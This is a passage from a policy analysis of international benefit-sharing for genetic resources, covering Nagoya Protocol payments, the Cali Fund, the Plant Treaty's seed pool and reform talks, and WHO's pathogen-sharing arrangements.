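These five countries account for roughly 92 per cent of the money, and India alone for about 65 per cent. All 22 together received an average of $6.2 million a year. Of the 65 countries that have access and benefit-sharing laws, 43 either reported receiving nothing or left the question blank. Some that left it blank may have received money, but probably few large payments are missing, because a government that had earned millions from its law would have good reason to report it.

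Some of the money never crossed a border. South Africa applies its requirements equally to domestic and foreign applicants, and in 2018 an Indian high court ruled that Indian companies must share benefits too. A payment from an Indian maker of herbal medicines to an Indian biodiversity board is a domestic charge on the use of natural resources, not an exchange between countries. The international exchange is therefore smaller than $54 million, perhaps much smaller if Indian companies paid a large part of India's total. Van Vooren and Gevrenova caution that the reports are a limited guide to who pays and who benefits.

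The totals leave out non-monetary benefits, which most permits were probably meant to produce. Most of the reported permits were for non-commercial research, and only 17 parties reported issuing both commercial and non-commercial permits. A botanist who collects leaves to study evolution, for example, has no profits to share. Croatia, Ecuador, Malaysia, Panama and Tonga are among the countries that require non-commercial researchers to share their results, and Peru and South Africa require annual reports on how users are fulfilling their contracts. Such reports could eventually show what training and joint research providers receive. They could not by themselves establish additionality, because many scientists would work with local colleagues and send them the results anyway.

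It is also unclear how much of the money helps conservation, because national reports do not consistently show how governments spend it. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that the administrator of Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on running costs between 2020 and May 2025, which they calculate as 16 per cent of the $2.0 million in income that Brazil reported. This percentage is a poor guide to the fund's efficiency because it compares five years of costs with 25 years of income. It also excludes the cost of writing laws, reviewing applications and enforcing the rules.

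Even a well-run fund would face the problem that companies pay for access rather than conservation. A company usually needs only a small amount of material, and once it has a living culture or a synthetic copy, it no longer depends on the forest where a collector found the original. Its payment helps protect the forest only if the provider spends the money on protection or expects enough future customers to make protection worthwhile. With $6.2 million a year divided among 22 countries, few governments have probably changed their plans for land because of the money. In 2022, countries estimated the worldwide shortfall in biodiversity funding at $200 billion a year, more than 30,000 times as much.

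### What the rules cost

Van Vooren and Gevrenova report that complying with access rules costs a single large company between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and in a few cases more than $10 million. The company has to find out which of more than a hundred national laws covers each sample, record where the sample goes, and satisfy the authorities both in the country it came from and in the country where the research takes place. In Van Vooren and Gevrenova's experience, multinationals commonly spend far more on compliance than on the benefits they share.

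They publish no company accounts to support these figures, and they are not neutral. They advise pharmaceutical, food and cosmetics companies on these laws, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the Cali Fund, the new international fund for sequence data. Their clients would benefit if one predictable payment replaced many national claims. But their firm also earns fees from the complexity they criticise, so they have competing interests.

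Their main comparison does not depend on the highest figures. If only 13 companies spent $500,000 a year each, the total would be $6.5 million, more than the 22 countries received. The drug, seed and cosmetics industries certainly have more than 13 large companies, so companies probably spend more on the procedure than providers receive in money, although the ratio is unknown.

It does not follow that the protocol produces a net loss. A royalty moves money from the company to the provider, so royalties don't measure what the two sides gain together. That gain comes from research that goes ahead because a provider trusts the terms, and the loss includes research that people abandon because the paperwork is too slow. Both are much harder to observe than a payment. Some providers also value the recognition that the material is theirs, and Van Vooren and Gevrenova themselves describe the protocol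 as part of a cultural shift that was never only about finance.

The comparison does show that deals could cost less, because some of the money goes to lawyers and tracking systems. Case-by-case negotiation also favours large users. A multinational can spread the expense of one tracking system over thousands of samples, while a university laboratory has to learn the same national laws for only three. Governments can reduce the cost by putting applications online and publishing templates, as several have done. They can also agree on a single contract for everyone, as they did for crop seeds under the Plant Treaty.

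### Sequences without samples

Pharmaceutical, biotechnology and cosmetics companies have used open databases of genetic sequences for free (Mongabay, *We are walking a long path*, 2024), and many have made large profits from the resulting products.

A company that works from digital sequence information can avoid most of the Nagoya procedure. It does not need to enter the country, so it has no occasion to ask for consent. Without consent there is usually no contract or certificate, so the checkpoint has nothing to compare. Free sequences can also eliminate the surplus, as in the example of the soil fungus.

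A further problem is that researchers often compare thousands of sequences from many countries to find a pattern, and the product may not depend on any single one. In the fungus example, the product was worth 100 and each negotiation cost 10, so getting permission from ten countries would use up the product's entire value before any country was paid. A country whose sequence is one of thousands also has little leverage, because the company can leave that sequence out.

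Some providers have extended their laws to cover sequences. Of the 22 countries that reported payments, 14 have laws that apply to both physical material and sequence data, among them Brazil, Costa Rica, India and South Africa. These laws work best when the user still needs the physical sample. The provider can then require a contract under which the user owes a share of whatever it earns from the sequence, or may not publish it. But the contract binds only those who signed it, so once a scientist has published the sequence, others can download it without agreeing to anything. A ban on publication would prevent this, but it would also drive away academic collaborators, because many journals require authors to deposit their sequences.

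Providers could in theory act together to demand closed databases, but their own scientists and health services use the open ones, and closing them would slow research everywhere. In decision 15/9, adopted in December 2022, the parties to the Convention agreed that any solution should be consistent with open access to data. They also agreed to create a multilateral mechanism, in which users would pay into a common fund instead of negotiating with each country. But keeping access open ruled out the simplest way to make users pay, which is to deny the data to those who do not.

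### The Cali Fund

The parties set the terms of the new fund in Decision 16/2, adopted in Cali, Colombia, on 1 November 2024. The decision covers industries that benefit directly or indirectly from sequence data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, and biotechnology. A company in these industries should contribute if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. Public databases and public research institutions are not expected to pay.

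The two rates produce the same sum when profit is 10 per cent of revenue. Three invented companies show what happens at different margins.

| Company | Revenue | Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the thresholds for sales and profit | $50 million | $5 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Seed company with a low margin | $2 billion | $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |
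| Drug company with a high margin | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $25 million | $10 million |

A company that can choose between the rates will choose the smaller sum, so it will never pay more than 0.1 per cent of revenue. It may also choose to pay nothing. Net Zero Climate's *What just happened at COP16* points to the word "should" in the decision, which suggests that contributions are voluntary. Governments could pass laws requiring companies on their territory to pay, but the decision does not oblige governments to do so.

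The fund began operating in February 2025, and its first payment was $1,000. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026), citing Agence France-Presse. A single company with sales of $50 million would pay about seven times as much at the rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue. A draft study published by the CBD in 2026 estimates that the mechanism could raise between $5 million and $1 billion a year. To reach the upper figure at that rate, companies with combined sales of $1 trillion would have to take part.

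The bargaining account offers a simple explanation for the shortfall. A drug company that pays $10 million gets the same sequences as a rival that pays nothing, so each company may agree that providers deserve something and still prefer that the others pay. No provider can credibly threaten to withhold the data, because there is a public commitment to keep it open.

The plan, however, is to give contributors a certificate that others would not receive, which might protect them from separate national claims over sequence data. Its value would depend on how much trouble those claims would otherwise cause. Suppose it saves a company $3 million a year in legal work and risk. A company that has revenue of $1 billion and owes $1 million would gain by paying. The drug company in the table would pay $10 million for the same saving and be $7 million worse off. But if only a fifth of its sales came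 from products that use sequence data, and the fund charged it only for those, it would owe $2 million and have a reason to pay. As long as contributions remain voluntary, a narrower charge could therefore bring in more money than a broad one.

The certificate currently offers no such assurance, because the fund's rules leave national laws in place. A company could pay the fund and still receive a demand from Brazil or India. The draft study, as Van Vooren and Gevrenova summarise it, makes the upper estimate conditional on clear rules about who should pay, what the mechanism covers, how to calculate contributions, and whether taking part ends a company's exposure to national claims. Their clients have an interest in the last condition, but the argument is sound, since a company has little reason to pay for protection before its terms are defined.

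The fund may have received so little because companies are waiting for clearer rules, or because they do not intend to pay for data that they can get for free. The second explanation would become much more convincing if governments recognised the certificates and companies still did not pay.

### The conference in Armenia

By the time the parties met in Yerevan in October 2026 for the COP17 conference, the fund had also become a source of distrust. At a preparatory meeting in Nairobi in August, many developing countries complained that the mechanism had been put into operation without enough transparency, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026). They wanted this fixed before they would accept the meeting's recommendation.

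Most of the disputes that remained late in the conference were about the terms of the exchange. In *Ministerial Consultation*, a letter inviting ministers to talks on 28 October, the COP17 president asked whether the fund should start now and be reviewed in 2028, or wait until its rules were more refined. The questions on "money in" were whether companies should pay on their total revenue or be able to count only products that use sequence data, and whether certificates should be available at once. The question on "money out" was whether to start using the experts' formula for dividing the fund. Ministers also had to decide how to revise the memorandum of understanding under which the fund operates.

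The president then submitted a draft decision, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. It would reaffirm the rates of 1 per cent of profit and 0.1 per cent of revenue. It would leave the choice of whether to base contributions on total revenue or relevant products to a new working group, which would report to the next conference. Contributors could receive annual certificates on a transitional basis. Governments would report what they would have to do to give these certificates legal effect at home, so a company that pays early would still not know how much protection its payment provides.

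The draft would also let the steering committee distribute money before the final formula is ready, but only if the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected by October. Half would then go to governments and half to indigenous peoples and local communities. Of the governments' $75 million, $15 million would be divided equally among the eligible countries and $7.5 million would favour those with lower incomes. The other $52.5 million would be divided according to an index of each country's biodiversity that the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, already uses. Of the communities' $75 million, $7.5 million would go to those in developed countries and the rest to those elsewhere.

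None of these shares depends on whose sequences companies used. This avoids the impossible task of tracing each product to its sources, and it directs money to places with much to conserve. It also means that a country would receive the same amount whether it contributed many sequences or few. The Nagoya Protocol ties a payment to a particular sample, whereas the Cali Fund would work more like a small voluntary tax on certain industries to fund conservation and support poorer countries.

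Countries approved all the major negotiating texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The wording on sequence data may have changed between the president's draft and the final decision. The next conference is due in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028.

Public money still matters far more than payments from users. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding announced around the conference, including $560 million through the Global Environment Facility and one of its funds. But governments have also fallen behind on their part of the 1992 exchange. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. In Yerevan some major economies pressed for more countries to pay, and the compromise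 lets new donors "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference.

The CBD Alliance, a network of civil-society groups, argued in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that provider countries, indigenous peoples and local communities should have a real say in how sequence data is generated, accessed and used, as well as a claim on a fund. Control over access would restore some of the leverage that providers lost when the data became free to download. It would also conflict with the open access that the parties agreed to protect in 2022, which researchers in provider countries rely on too.

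## Crop seeds: the Plant Treaty's standard contract and shared fund

A new wheat variety can descend from dozens of older ones that farmers in many countries developed. If 20 of those countries each charged 3.5 per cent of net profits, as Ethiopia did in the contract described above, the breeder would have to negotiate 20 contracts and owe 70 per cent of the profit. The Plant Treaty avoids this by having members put seeds into a common pool, from which breeders take them under one standard material transfer agreement. Any payment goes to a shared fund instead of the country the seed came from.

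Governments adopted the treaty in 2001 under the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). It now has 155 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025). They include the United States, which never joined the Biodiversity Convention. The pool covers 35 groups of food crops, such as wheat, rice and maize, and 29 forage species.

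### How pooling changes the bargain

The contract is FAO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* (2006). The provider must supply seed quickly and charge no more than the minimal cost, but need not track individual samples. The recipient can accept the terms by clicking a button or opening the package. It may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, which rules out drug development. It may not claim intellectual property that limits others' access to the seed in the form received. If it passes the seed on, the next user must accept the same contract. Only one payment is due on a variety bred from several samples.

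By August 2025, providers in 69 countries had reported 116,763 of these contracts, covering more than 7 million samples, according to FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025). That is about 60 samples per contract. The parties did not bargain over any of the samples.

In exchange for this saving, providers give up most of their leverage. A government cannot set its own price for seed in the pool, and it earns nothing extra if that seed proves valuable. Its main remaining choice is how much seed to make available, which varies widely between governments.

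| Country | Samples in long- or medium-term storage | Reported as available in the pool | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 120,975 | 120,975 | 100% |
| United States | 622,683 | 526,182 | 85% |
| Brazil | 260,017 | 75,580 | 29% |
| India | 278,278 | 26,363 | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 847,653 | 17,655 | 2% |
| Argentina | 18,420 | 0 | 0% |

A government's share may be low for reasons other than holding out for money. National collections contain many plants not on the list, and some governments may not have reported everything they share. Britain's figure is lower than India's, although Britain is not usually counted among the countries demanding payment.

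Withholding listed crops such as wheat or rice would achieve little, because others already hold much of the seed and will give it to anyone who accepts the contract. CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, makes about 809,000 samples available. Together with the United States, Australia and Canada, it accounts for about two thirds of the 2.6 million samples in the pool. *The Lima standoff and the rise of "biodiversity cartels"*, an opinion article in Down To Earth, suggests that developing countries are beginning to recognise their collective bargaining power, but a cartel would come too late for these crops. Providers have more leverage over crops not yet on the list.

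The pool is also open to recipients in countries that have not joined the treaty. They account for 10,449 of the contracts, so breeders can get seed even if their government stays out.

### What a seed company owes

A company can choose between two ways of paying. Under the first, it pays 0.77 per cent (written in the contract as 1.1 per cent less 30 per cent) of its sales of a product that contains material from the pool, but only if it restricts others from using that product for further research and breeding. Under the second, it pays 0.5 per cent of all its sales of that crop for at least ten years, whether or not its products contain material from the pool or are restricted in this way.

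A company that sells $40 million of maize seed a year, including $10 million of a restricted variety bred from the pool, would owe $77,000 a year under the first option and $200,000 under the second. The second option would be cheaper only if restricted varieties from the pool made up more than 65 per cent of its maize sales, or about $26 million. Few companies are likely to depend on the pool that heavily, so most have little reason to choose the second option.

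The company can also owe nothing, because the contract only encourages it to pay if it lets rivals breed from its $10 million variety. Plant variety rights, a form of intellectual property for new varieties, usually leave rivals free to do this, while patents often do not. The rationale is that a company already gives something back by leaving its variety open to other breeders. But a very profitable variety can then produce no money for the fund.

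A company also owes nothing if it sells its product as a commodity, or if it obtained the seed without signing the contract. ProSpecieRara (2025), a Swiss organisation that conserves traditional varieties, reports that the US Department of Agriculture does not require the contract for transfers within the United States. Since 2025 the department has also exempted material that cannot be used to grow new plants, such as leaves and DNA samples.

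Even when a company eventually has to pay, the payment can come years after it takes the seed, because breeders first have to cross the seed with other lines, select among the offspring and test the results. If this takes 12 years, a sample sent in 2007 will not produce a payment until 2019. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a payment of $77,000 due in 12 years is worth about $43,000 today. Most breeding lines never become commercial varieties and so produce no payment at all.

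By then, the fund depends largely on the company's own account of what it used. The company must report its sales each year, and FAO, acting for the pool, can ask for information and begin a dispute that may end in binding arbitration. The contract is easy to use because nobody has to track individual samples, but this also makes it hard to enforce, since FAO may not know which companies to ask.

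### What the fund has received

Users have paid very little. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025), a paper for the treaty's working group on reform, lists every contribution from the fund's creation to 16 May 2025.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by users of the pool | $824,680 | 2.2% |
| Voluntary contributions from governments and the European Commission | $33,118,873 | 90% |
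| International Fund for Agricultural Development | $1,500,000 | 4.1% |
| Voluntary contributions from seed industry associations | $1,401,929 | 3.8% |
| Other | $7,952 | 0.02% |
| Total | $36,853,434 | 100% |

One Dutch vegetable seed company, Nunhems, paid $732,301 of the user total, or 89 per cent. Only five other users have paid anything, and one of them paid $218. Users have paid about 12 cents for each sample transferred. At the 0.77 per cent rate, their payments correspond to $107 million in sales over the whole life of the fund. The seed industry sells about $54 billion a year, according to Karas (2025), in *Can nations hammer out a deal to preserve crop diversity?*

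The delay between taking seed and selling a variety explains some of this, but probably not most of it, because breeders had been using the contract for 18 years by 2025. The exemption for unrestricted varieties probably matters more, though FAO's figures do not show how many products used it.

Norway and Italy together gave $21.8 million, more than 26 times as much as all users combined. The United States, home to some of the largest seed companies, does not appear among the donors. The fund chooses projects through calls for proposals, and its fifth round approved 28 projects worth $11 million. Donors' contributions do not rise when companies take more seed, and a donor can stop giving without losing access. These contributions are therefore better described as aid than as one side of an exchange, though farmers may benefit just as much as if companies had paid for the projects. Some donors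 might have spent the money on agriculture in poor countries anyway.

### Seed as the main benefit

Defenders of the treaty can reply that the fund was never the main benefit, because countries also receive seed. CGIAR reports that its centres sent out about 6.1 million samples between January 2007 and August 2025, 80 per cent of them to developing countries and countries in transition to market economies. Most were improved lines from the centres' own breeding programmes, which can be more useful to a national breeder than unimproved seed from a gene bank.

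This is a serious argument. If negotiating separate terms had cost just $500 more per contract and all 116,763 transfers had still gone ahead, the extra cost would have been $58 million, well above the fund's total income. Many of them would probably not have gone ahead, and breeders would have lost the use of that seed.

It is harder to say how much of the exchange the treaty caused. Tsioumani (2016) points out in *Beyond Access and Benefit-Sharing* that farmers and breeders exchanged seed freely for centuries, and that the benefit they shared was the seed itself. CGIAR dates from 1971, three decades before the treaty. The treaty therefore added little access compared with what existed before. But under the Biodiversity Convention, governments could have required permission for each sample. If many would have done so for wheat and rice, the treaty preserved an exchange that would probably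 have shrunk without it.

Crops outside the list make up only 5 per cent of the material sent under the standard contract. This might be because listing a crop leads to more sharing of its seed, but breeders may also want the unlisted crops less, and some of those crops are sent under other contracts.

Sample counts also do not show who gains most, because a company with a large breeding programme can turn one sample into a product, while a country with few breeders may be unable to use a thousand samples. Many users have read the contract as giving them no clear right to sell seed from the pool unless they first breed something new from it. Legal experts advising the reform talks concluded that the contract can be read more broadly, which would help countries with little breeding capacity.

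Access is therefore probably the treaty's largest benefit, but it is a weak reward for providers. Companies in rich countries get it too, and countries do not get more access by contributing more seed.

### Why reform failed in Lima

Governments began negotiating changes in 2013, mainly to get more money from users. The talks collapsed in 2019, resumed in 2022 and ended without agreement in Lima, Peru, in November 2025. The linked disputes were over how companies should pay, whether they should pay for using digital sequence information, and which crops the pool should cover.

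Most developing countries wanted every company to pay by subscription. A subscriber would pay a share of its total seed sales each year and could take anything in the pool, so money would arrive before any new variety reached the market, and nobody would have to trace a product back to a sample. Many developed countries wanted to keep a single-access option alongside the subscription, under which a company pays only on products bred from what it took. FAO's *Report of the Ad Hoc Open-ended Working Group* (2025) records the rates negotiators suggested.

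| Option | Payment based on | Suggested rates |
|---|---|---|
| Full subscription | All seed sales | 0.01% to 0.15% |
| Single access, restricted product | Sales of that product | 0.77% to 2.5% |
| Single access, unrestricted product | Sales of that product | 0.1% to 1% |

All of these payments would have been mandatory, closing the exemption for unrestricted varieties. Small subscribers would have paid nothing; the suggested cut-offs were between $10 million and $50 million in yearly sales.

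Giving companies a choice would have weakened the subscription. Suppose the maize company sells $100 million of seed a year in total, and its new variety takes 12 years to develop and then brings in $10 million a year for ten years. A subscription at 0.1 per cent would cost $100,000 a year, or $2.2 million over the 22 years. Single access at 1.5 per cent would cost $150,000 a year for ten years, or $1.5 million, and nothing if the breeding failed. The company would choose single access, and the fund would again receive nothing from it during the 12 years of development.

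The industry objected that subscribers pay for a great deal of seed they will never use. Michael Keller, who heads the International Seed Federation, told Karas that companies were ready to pay 0.01 per cent of turnover, but that at 1 per cent or even far less, perhaps nobody would subscribe. Companies have an interest in a low rate, but the threat is believable because they can breed from their own collections. Even 0.01 per cent of the industry's $54 billion turnover would be $5.4 million a year, over six times what users have paid in total. This is an upper limit, since small companies would be exempt and others might not subscribe.

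Developing countries wanted the contract to require payments for the use of sequence data, because otherwise a company could use the sequence and avoid paying for the seed. Some developed countries replied that the treaty does not cover such data. The European Commission's *General Negotiation Principles* (2025) made the legal argument that governments had not agreed on a definition, and that an undefined term would create uncertainty in a binding contract. The Commission also wanted a subscription to count towards what a company owes the Cali Fund, so that companies would not pay twice. However, this could let them meet both claims with one small payment.

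The third dispute was over a Swiss proposal to extend the pool to all plant genetic resources for food and agriculture. Developed countries and seed companies argued that a longer list would attract more users and so more money. In Seed World Europe (2025), an industry representative predicted that a narrow scope would limit participation. Developing countries cited their sovereignty over the seeds, and the Group of 77, their main negotiating bloc, would consider expansion only in a package that raised the fund's income and covered sequence data. They had already shared 64 crops and received almost nothing from users, so they had little reason to add the rest in return for a promise of later payment.

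This was a commitment problem because providers cannot take seed back, while companies can decide each year whether to subscribe. To reduce the risk, negotiators discussed gradual expansion and letting countries exclude particular species. One disputed clause would have barred the fund from supporting projects on a species in any country that had excluded that species, tying benefits to contributions more closely than the current rules do.

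On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed adopting a revised contract at once, leaving the payment rates and the crop list until the next session, in 2027, and having an advisory group study sequence data. Developing countries refused, because they would have had to accept the single-access option without knowing the price, and the contract would have contained no mandatory payment for sequence data. The United States said it had no mandate to continue the talks unless the meeting adopted the contract.

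Accounts of the failure differ. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), written for a campaign group that supports the developing countries' position, reports that delegates received the official text only an hour before the final plenary. It blames Norway and Switzerland for resisting a late compromise that would have reopened the text in 2027. Seed World's *Is Multilateralism Dead?*, an industry commentary, puts more weight on the refusal of many African and Latin American countries to accept an imperfect deal. The rushed procedure clearly damaged trust, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin doubts that even another week would have produced agreement. Some proposed payment rates differed by a factor of ten or more.

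The treaty's members had still not agreed on reform when FAO published its *Message from the Secretary* (2026), which acknowledges the failure and lists other priorities, such as farmers' rights and training. The 2006 contract remains in force, so companies can still take listed seed without paying in advance. The delay therefore hurts them less than it hurts the countries waiting for money, though they do not get the easier access to other crops that they wanted. In Seed World's *Discussions to Modernize International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources Fail*, Keller raises the idea of a "system of the willing", in which a smaller group would go ahead alone. Such a group could agree on payments more easily, but it could not open the collections of countries that stayed out.

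## Viruses for vaccines: the influenza framework and the Pandemic Agreement

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird influenza virus, to the laboratories that study influenza for the World Health Organization (WHO). By then the virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesian officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO, and they expected rich countries to buy most of it. They argued that the Biodiversity Convention gave Indonesia sovereignty over the virus, and therefore a right to set terms for its use.

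The refusal gave Indonesia leverage because nobody else could easily supply the same viruses. H5N1 seldom passed from one person to another, so the strains that infected Indonesians circulated mostly among Indonesian poultry. A vaccine made from a Vietnamese strain might protect poorly against them, and manufacturers at that time generally needed a physical sample to begin work. Other governments also wanted the samples for early warning, since changes in the virus could show that it was getting better at infecting people. Indonesia's threat to keep withholding samples was believable because it was already doing so, even though this meant foreign laboratories could no longer help it track its own outbreak.

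Indonesia would have lost this leverage in a pandemic, because every country would soon have had patients to take samples from. It therefore had to bargain before a pandemic for vaccine it would receive only during one, and it needed a promise that companies and governments would keep even when they no longer needed its samples.

### What companies owe for using the network

WHO's member states unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after about four years of negotiation. It is a resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, so countries did not have to ratify it. The framework binds companies only through the contracts they sign.

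The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal ones. Countries share the covered viruses through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network that in 2023 included 151 national influenza centres in 127 countries. The national centres test samples from patients and send unusual ones to a few specialised WHO centres. Those centres analyse the viruses, prepare versions suitable for vaccine production and send these to manufacturers.

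Companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs or tests and use the network owe WHO an annual cash payment called the partnership contribution. Governments set the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56 million in 2010, so the target is $28 million a year. Because the total depends on costs, it does not rise when influenza vaccines become more profitable, unless governments revise it.

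A company that receives a potential pandemic virus from the network must also sign a standard material transfer agreement with WHO. The Plant Treaty's contract is the same for everyone, but this one contains a menu. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to choose at least two of six commitments, which include:

- donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line
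- reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices
- donating antiviral drugs, or reserving them at affordable prices
- licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

A company can therefore meet its obligations without donating any vaccine, for example by reserving doses at affordable prices and granting licences. This choice of commitments makes it easier for companies to sign, but WHO cannot know how much vaccine it will get until it has negotiated with each one.

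### Cash now, vaccine later

Some of these benefits have arrived, but the largest are due only if an influenza pandemic occurs. The totals below come from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, except the cash reserve, which comes from WHO's 2023 progress report, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*.

| Benefit | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership contributions | $350 million collected | Partly spent, on work in 86 countries and on administration |
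| Cash reserve for responding to a pandemic | $76.7 million in June 2023 | Waiting for a pandemic |
| Vaccine | About 11% of future pandemic production | Waiting for a pandemic |
| Antiviral drugs | Up to 5 million treatment courses | Waiting for a pandemic |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 | Waiting for a pandemic |

The $350 million is more than 400 times what users of the Plant Treaty's seed pool have paid, and over six times the payments that countries reported under the Nagoya Protocol. Companies also pay nearly everything they owe, though often late. According to the progress report, WHO had received 97 to 99 per cent of the contributions due for each year from 2013 to 2021. It had received only 52 per cent of the 2022 contributions by the end of that year, and 68 per cent by the following June.

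The framework probably collects more because few companies make influenza products, and WHO knows who they are. These companies also need the network every year, whereas a seed company can take a sample once and never return. Seasonal influenza viruses keep changing, and the network selects the strains for new vaccines. The framework's contract does not cover seasonal viruses, but manufacturers still have reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories that supply them.

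WHO has spent the money on laboratories, surveillance, regulation and planning. From January 2022 to June 2023 it held 151 training sessions, involving 61 countries, on detecting and responding to outbreaks. All 48 recipient countries it tracked had a process for approving pandemic products by the end of 2022, up from 41 a year earlier. But the number of recipients that had developed or updated a pandemic plan stayed at 37 out of 65, short of the 2023 target of 45.

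These figures leave the money's additional effect uncertain because they do not compare recipients with similar countries that received none. Huvos (2026) explains in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* that the money supplements other funding, which makes its separate effect hard to identify. The head of Egypt's drug regulator calls the support a "game changer" that helped the agency reach a high WHO rating. This is weak evidence because it is a recipient's testimonial on a WHO anniversary page, but it does name a specific result.

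The vaccine commitments are worth much more than the cash. In 2023 WHO estimated that it had secured more than 420 million doses, about 10 per cent of expected production at the time. That would provide one dose for about one person in 20 worldwide, or two doses for one in 40. WHO would receive the doses as a share of production, so a slow start in the factories would delay them too.

WHO now has more than 100 contracts. Most of them must be with research institutions and makers of other products, because in 2022 WHO counted only 32 manufacturers of influenza vaccines and antivirals, and 14 of them (44 per cent) had signed, the same share as in 2021. The signatories must still include some large companies, because they account for a tenth of world production.

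Nobody has tested these contracts in an emergency. The last influenza pandemic began in 2009, two years before the framework, and the contracts did not apply to COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. In the next influenza pandemic, companies will owe doses to WHO just when the governments of the countries where they have factories want those doses most. The contracts only partly solve Indonesia's original problem, because they bind the companies but not those governments, which have not signed them and could still ban exports.

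### Do access rules slow down sharing?

The framework was meant to improve the supply of samples as well as vaccine. WHO's main indicator is the share of countries with human cases of animal influenza that sent potential pandemic viruses to the network. It fell from 80 per cent in 2021 to 57 per cent in 2022. But the 2022 figure covers only seven countries, four of which shared, and one more would have raised it to 71 per cent. Some of the other three may have had no usable sample to send. The indicator also records only whether a country shared, so a virus that arrived after ten months counts the same as one that arrived after a week.

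Drug companies argue that access and benefit-sharing rules delay the response to outbreaks. In *The Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing System*, Berman and Sharma (2024) trace this argument to the industry's experience with the Nagoya Protocol. They report that of 137 countries that had ratified the protocol, 77 restrict access to physical samples of pathogens and 39 restrict access to genetic sequence data. These counts show how many countries have laws that could delay a shipment, but not how long any shipment waited.

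Measuring the delay would require knowing at least when a laboratory requested each sample and when it arrived. It would also require a comparison with samples that needed no permit, since couriers and biosafety paperwork cause delays too.

In the first half of 2023, WHO counted 123 shipments of influenza viruses or patient specimens from 86 countries using its shipping fund, up from 92 shipments from 69 countries a year earlier. WHO attributes the rise to recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic and to more influenza in circulation, so it is not evidence for or against access rules.

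Even so, permits probably cause some delay, since the Nagoya procedure has several steps and authorities do not always reply to inquiries. A wait of a few weeks matters little to a cosmetics company but could be serious in an outbreak. The industry also has an interest in arguing that permits cause delay, since open access would spare it payments as well as paperwork.

### Article 12 and the missing annex

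The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly because rich countries got vaccines first during the COVID-19 pandemic. Article 12 creates a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system, which would extend the influenza framework's basic exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and sequence data quickly, and manufacturers would share the resulting products.

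In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its production of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests. It would donate at least half of this and reserve the rest at affordable prices. Berman and Sharma compared drafts and found that these shares have hardly changed since October 2023, when negotiators were considering a 10 per cent donation and another 10 per cent at affordable prices. Most of the disagreement since then has been about who must sign a contract and when.

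The article is much vaguer about a public health emergency of international concern, a lower level of alarm that WHO has declared for outbreaks such as Ebola. It requires the system to include "options regarding access" to products but sets no fixed share. This matters most to countries where dangerous outbreaks often begin, because they may supply samples for years without any outbreak becoming a pandemic.

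Governments left the details to an annex, which a working group has been negotiating since July 2025. They cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. According to Knowledge Ecology International (KEI, 2026), a group that campaigns on access to medicines, a draft from spring 2026 had 7,882 words and 450 brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time, and on 22 May the World Health Assembly gave them another year.

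### Keeping the data or letting it travel

When talks resumed in July 2026, the Africa Group proposed what it calls a federated model and the European Union (EU) proposed a hybrid model. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a report for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The two models differ on where samples and data would be kept, how users would get them, and when users' obligations would begin.

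Under the federated model, samples and data stay with the country that supplied them or with a regional centre. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, describes how it would work:

1. A user registers once with a central catalogue and receives a credential.
2. The catalogue sends each of the user's requests to the country or regional centre that holds the data.
3. The user accepts any terms that the holder has added. A manufacturer must also accept a data access agreement with the holder and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO, promising 10 per cent of its products as a donation and 10 per cent at cost.
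4. The holder's computers run the analysis, and the user receives only the results.

The last step is meant to address how easily a sequence can be copied. A company that never receives the data must return to the holder for every new analysis, and the holder can refuse if the company has broken its contract. Providers would regain the kind of control that Indonesia had over physical samples in 2007.

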